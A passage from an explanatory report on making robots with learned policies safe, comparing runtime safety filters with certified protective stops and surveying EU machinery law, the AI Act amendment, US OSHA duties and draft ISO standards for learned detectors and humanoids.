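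Another remedy is to change only the arm's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has chosen. Before each short movement, the filter verifies that the arm can still brake safely, as the safety shield of Thumm and colleagues does. The paper compares this filter with a control barrier function on a real arm that sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. The arm finished the task in 80 percent of attempts when the filter slowed it along its path and in 43 percent when the control barrier function pushed it off that path. The policy received no speed readings, so that moving slowly wouldn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

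Near people, slowing the arm along its path seems a better default than steering it around them, because a person will usually move out of the way. Slowing also makes the arm's movements easier for people to predict. Steering makes more sense around an object like a milk carton, which won't move out of the way.

### Comparing a filter with a stop

| | Protective stop | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
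| Reliability | Engineers can calculate a hardware failure rate | Depends on the robot model, the sensing and the solver as well as the hardware |
| Certification | Established standards and certified parts | Harder, because more software and more assumptions need checking |
| Lost work | Every stop interrupts the task | Work often continues, but a correction can make the task fail |
| Harms covered | Mainly the robot's moving body | Any danger that designers can define and sensors can measure |

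The clearest advantage of filters is that they can cover harms that a separation stop doesn't when a person has a good reason to be within the robot's reach. A filter could limit how far the robot tilts a full cup, or keep a blade pointing away from people. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) applies a filter to a hazard in dismantling batteries, using the geometry of the workcell to decide when to intervene.

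The filter's main weakness is that it is hard to certify. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) lists three things industry needs from a filter: certified compliance with its limits, predictable computing time and settings that engineers can understand. A laser scanner with a fixed field comes much closer to meeting all three than a filter that relies on a vision-language model to identify the hazard.

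A filter allows more output than a stop, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears, because a stop doesn't have to use a fixed protected zone. Bajrami and colleagues cite an earlier controller that adjusted the zone while the arm moved. Under idealised sensing, it cut task time by up to 60.8 percent compared with a fixed zone.

### Using both, with the stop as the last resort

A robot can have a filter for ordinary encounters and a certified stop for when the filter fails. Then only the stop needs a performance level, and developers can improve the filter without changing the certified equipment.

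The arm in the earlier distance example needs a separation of 1.05 metres at 1 m/s but only 0.50 metres at 0.25 m/s. If the filter slows the arm to 0.25 m/s before a worker comes within 1.05 metres, it can keep working until the worker is 0.50 metres away. If the filter fails to slow it, a safety function that measures both speed and distance stops the arm at 1.05 metres. The filter also reduces how often the stop is needed, as would a policy that keeps its distance from people.

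However, a stop that assumes people walk at 1.6 m/s also limits what the filter can gain. In Parma and colleagues' simulation, the arm that completed only 41 cycles slowed down based on that same assumption. Putting the same rule behind their filter would probably remove much of its advantage. Keeping that advantage would require measuring people's movements reliably enough for a safety function. Parma and colleagues report that certified tracking systems have begun to reach the market.

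For small robot arms, the last resort could instead allow gentle contact. In an experiment by Römer and colleagues, a robot took blocks from a person's moving hand while a filter limited the energy of any impact to 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. One policy completed 97 percent of the handovers without exceeding the limits.

A balancing humanoid is a harder case because it may fall when it stops. Existing filters for humanoids also depend on favourable conditions. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one filter that gets obstacle positions from a headset and another that requires the layout of the surroundings to be known in advance.

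The filter and the stop should also use different sensors, so that they don't both miss the same crouching worker. If the stop has its own laser scanner, the plant can use the log of stops to check the filter. If stops become more frequent after a software update, the filter or the policy has probably become worse at keeping the arm away from people.

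## What do laws and certifiers now demand of robots with learned behaviour?

A robot maker can send a retrained policy to every robot of a given model overnight. The new policy may behave differently from the one examined before the robots went on sale, and machinery law has traditionally concentrated on that examination. The European Union has rewritten its law partly to address such software, while the United States leaves most of the work of ensuring safety to employers.

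### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Recent delays to parts of the EU's AI law don't move that date, as Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out. The regulation keeps the familiar hazard analysis and order of remedies, and adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy:

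- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that carries out a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must last for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why.

A designer can enforce a robot's movement space with the same monitored limits that protect people from a conventional arm. The robot's task is harder to define and enforce. A definition as broad as the bench robot's would still allow it to drop a hot iron into a bin, and something other than the learned policy has to enforce a narrower one.

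The hazard analysis must also cover hazards that the maker can foresee at the time of sale from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address hazards nobody foresaw.

Some requirements that apply to every machine are hard for humanoids to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use, a power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop what it is holding. A two-legged robot that collapses without power seems to break the first two rules and probably the third. A humanoid maker could rely on a clause for cases where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, in which the regulation only requires the maker to come as close to it as possible.

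Authorities can demand a machine's source code if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a form that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". That description fits the palletiser's taught program well, but not a learned policy. An inspector could read the code that runs the network and still not know what the robot will do with a knife.

### Is a fixed policy "self-evolving"?

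The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or any trained network, including one that stays fixed after training. Nearly all the learned policies and detectors in use today are fixed, so the narrower reading would exclude them.

The certification company Intertek (2025) argues for the broader meaning, under which the law covers behaviour that comes from learning, whenever the learning took place. Intertek cites no court or regulator, and it sells assurance services for AI, so the broader meaning would bring it customers. The law's phrases "learning phase" and "intended evolution" suit a machine that changes after sale. But if the law's term covered only such machines, a maker could avoid the extra rules by freezing a network, even though the network would remain just as hard to inspect.

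The broader reading better fits the law's purpose for a detector of people, and a maker would be wise to plan for it. Official guidance hasn't settled which reading is right. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* described a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the text on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the official guide on 5 November, but the drafters still hadn't fully agreed on the AI text. The official guide won't be binding in any case, so a court could read the term differently.

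### Which parts need an outside assessor

For most machines, the maker carries out its own assessment and declares that the machine complies. For some, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The European Union puts learned safety components in the strictest category:

| Part of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned detector that triggers the stop | Always a notified body |
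| Conventional scanner or safety controller | The maker, if it follows listed standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Learned policy that only chooses movements | The maker, as part of the whole robot |

The first row is based on the broader reading of "self-evolving". If the learned detector is built into a robot, the notified body has to examine only the detector. A humanoid could therefore come with an outside certificate for the network that detects people even though nobody outside the company has examined the network that decides what the robot does with a bottle of bleach.

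A learned policy needs no outside assessment as long as it is not part of the safety function. The maker still has to analyse the policy's hazards, keep a technical file and take legal responsibility for the declaration of conformity.

Whether a learned policy counts as a safety function depends partly on what the maker claims. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Suppose the bench robot's maker trains the policy to leave hot irons alone and lists that training as the measure that prevents fires. The policy then arguably serves a protective measure, which would require the involvement of a notified body. If the maker instead fits a thermal switch and describes the training as a quality improvement, the policy falls outside the definition. This usefully encourages makers to prefer simple hardware, but it also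 gives them a reason to leave training out of the safety file when they are relying on it.

A humanoid's balance software also helps protect people, so a maker that uses a learned controller for balancing should expect a notified body to ask about that controller.

Existing standards offer little help with any of these questions. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that officials were reviewing about 670 standards written for the old directive and would add restrictions where these don't meet new requirements, such as those on AI. A maker that fully follows a restricted standard may still have to prove separately that its AI complies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until new ones appear, and also to consider the state of science and technology, to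 avoid liability.

Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. If the product has to meet new AI or cybersecurity requirements, the European Commission says the maker can get a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone instead of a full reassessment.

### How the AI Act applies since July 2026

Under the original AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a robot with a learned safety component would have had to comply with both that act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale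 and reporting serious incidents.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that legislators meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. KAN, a German occupational safety body, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

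The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements do. A learned detector sold in that period must still meet the regulation's general rules and pass assessment by a notified body. Once standards are listed under the AI Act, its maker can also follow them to gain a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements.

The amendment also clarifies what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble excludes AI meant only for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance, and a policy that packs boxes fits that description. But the definition also includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons", which seems to cover a policy that controls an arm holding a knife.

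A policy that only chooses movements will probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act of 2024. The Act puts a product's AI in that category only if the product law also requires an outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require one for such a policy. The new requirements are likely to make learned detectors safer, but they may not cover the software that can cause scalds, fires and falling boxes.

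### What American law and inspectors cover

The United States has no equivalent examination before sale. OSHA does not approve robots, and the general duty it enforces falls on the employer who puts a robot to work, not on the company that trained it. To show that an employer broke this duty, OSHA generally has to establish that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it.

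It is easy to establish that a swinging robot arm is a recognised hazard, because ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, describes the hazard and the remedies. No such standard describes a robot that tidies a hot iron into a bin of paper towels. That hazard may become recognised only after the first fire, too late to protect anyone who was standing beside the bin.

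A humanoid may also carry an inspection label from a field evaluation, in which a testing laboratory typically examines one unit where the customer has installed it, mainly for the risk of electric shock and fire. This check is useful for a machine with a large battery, but the label applies only to that unit, not to the model. The inspector doesn't measure how often the robot falls or overlooks a crouching worker, or test what its policy does with an unfamiliar object.

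### Standards that are still drafts

ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance. In June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, when committee members comment on a draft, and gave no publication date. A public draft and a vote normally come next, usually followed by a final text. Le Fil Robotique reported in September that a guide for manufacturers had reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found none of them published. The standard is very unlikely to appear before the Machinery Regulation applies. Even after publication, European makers would gain a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had listed a European version. In the United States, the trade association A3 has a technical report for similar machines, TR R15.108, but it offers guidance rather than requirements.

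ISO/IEC TS 22440 matters more for learned detectors. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is writing it with the IEC's functional safety specialists, and companies such as Agility Robotics contribute. It is meant to set requirements where ISO/IEC TR 5469 only gives advice. Until it is finished, a notified body examining a learned detector has to decide largely for itself how much testing is enough, and two bodies could reach different conclusions about the same network.

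EN 50742, a European standard on protection against corruption, is further along. The European Commission recorded a target of October 2026 for its publication. The standard deals with tampering, so it affects how a maker may deliver updates, but complying with it doesn't show that an authentic update is safe.

### A retrained policy arrives overnight

Suppose a European warehouse buys a robot arm in March 2027 to pack small cardboard boxes. A laser scanner triggers its protective stop on one side, and a learned camera detector does so on the other. In June, the maker sends a retrained policy that packs faster and can also handle glass bottles. The safety equipment doesn't change.

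| Existing assessment | Does it still stand? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of the scanner, safety controller and brakes | Yes, if the update can't alter them | The maker confirms the separation |
| Separation distance | Yes, if it assumes the highest speed, reach and load that the safety functions allow | The integrator checks the assumptions |
| Measurements of contact force | For the old boxes, but not for a bottle that may break | The integrator measures again |
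| Hazard analysis of tasks and objects | Not for glass or the faster pace | The maker, with the integrator and employer for the site |
| Tests of how the policy behaves | No | The maker repeats them |
| Notified body's certificate for the detector | Yes, if the detector's network is unchanged | Nobody, unless the maker retrains it too |

The first two rows still hold after the update because they do not depend on the policy. The faster policy may still trigger the stop more often, so the warehouse should compare the stop logs from before and after the update.

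If the maker had retrained the detector as well, the certificate might no longer cover it. Under EU type examination, a notified body approves a particular design, and changes that may affect compliance need further approval. Under another procedure, the notified body approves and supervises the maker's whole quality system, including design and testing. This seems better suited to networks that change often, provided the assessor examines the tests for each release and not just the paperwork describing them.

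### When an update is a substantial modification

A substantial modification makes whoever carries it out legally responsible as the manufacturer. The European Union includes changes made "by physical or digital means", so new software can qualify. The change must meet all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
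3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It then requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

The June update probably isn't a substantial modification, because the maker planned and sent it. The maker remains responsible for the robot either way. But it is unclear how specific a plan has to be. A sentence in the technical file such as "we will improve the policy from time to time" could make every later change count as planned. A more sensible rule would count an update as planned only if it keeps to tasks, objects and limits that the maker has already analysed, which would exclude the glass bottles here. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported "slow progress" on this part of the guide.

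Suppose the warehouse retrains the policy itself so that the arm can lift crates heavier than the instructions allow. The arm now takes longer to stop, so the integrator has to add a second scanner and connect it to the safety controller. This meets all four conditions. The warehouse becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot and has to carry out a hazard analysis, prepare a technical file, declare conformity and apply the CE marking. If the integrator could solve the problem by enlarging the existing scanner's field, it would be less certain that the change met all four conditions, because no protective device would be added.

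The definition works well for a change such as fitting a press with a bigger motor, but its fourth condition makes it work poorly when a robot learns a new skill. Suppose the warehouse teaches the robot to use cleaning products, and it may now mix two that give off a poisonous gas. This is a serious new hazard that the maker didn't plan, but no guard or scanner would prevent it, and it has nothing to do with stability or strength, so the change may not count as substantial. If it doesn't, the employer still has duties under workplace safety law, but nobody has to assess the robot again as a new product.

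A householder who substantially modifies a robot for personal use, however, doesn't legally become its manufacturer. That is fair, since a householder could hardly write a technical file, but it leaves a gap if home robots learn new chores from their owners.

The regulation does at least make changes traceable. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence when somebody modifies its software. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. If a worker is hurt in July, investigators should be able to tell that the policy changed in June. It will be easier to learn whether the change mattered if the maker has kept the old version and can run both versions on the same scene.

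American law has no similar test for the same update. The employer would have to consider whether the workplace was still free of recognised hazards, and the purchase contract might require the integrator to repeat the risk assessment. The update would not affect the field inspection label, because the label never covered the learned policy.

### Who should write the rules?

Makers have good arguments for leaving the details to consensus standards. Engineers who build balancing robots know how these machines fail, and a committee can revise a test method without waiting for a parliament to change the law. International standards also spare a company from meeting different rules in every country. About half of the roughly 800 harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive are also ISO or IEC standards, according to the European Commission.

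That case is weakest on speed. The last revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, and vision-language-action models went from research demonstrations to products in less than half that time. The Commission concluded in its own review of European standardisation that it needs to list standards faster and involve more small companies. Errors can last even in long-established fields. At the April meeting, France formally objected to a 2013 standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on rollover accidents, and the meeting deferred the matter to the next one.

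The objection about industry influence is harder to assess. Robot makers hold leading positions on the humanoid standard, but there are some outside checks. Consultants review standards against the law before the Commission lists them, and governments can object, as France did. In the April discussion, some stakeholders proposed settling disagreements with consultants by adopting the most restrictive option, to save time. But workers and small firms rarely have the time or staff for years of meetings, even though the people a robot might injure have the most to lose from a lenient limit.

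The European Union has two ways to act if standards are late or inadequate. The Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something that doesn't meet the request. It can also add a category of machine to the list that always needs a notified body, which could one day include humanoids or robots with learned policies. To do so, it must find a serious inherent risk and consider accident data from at least the previous four years. Robots that are new or still work behind barriers will have produced little such data. However, the Commission can also add a risky category because the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain, and the difficulty of listing a learned robot's possible behaviours is a clear example of that uncertainty.
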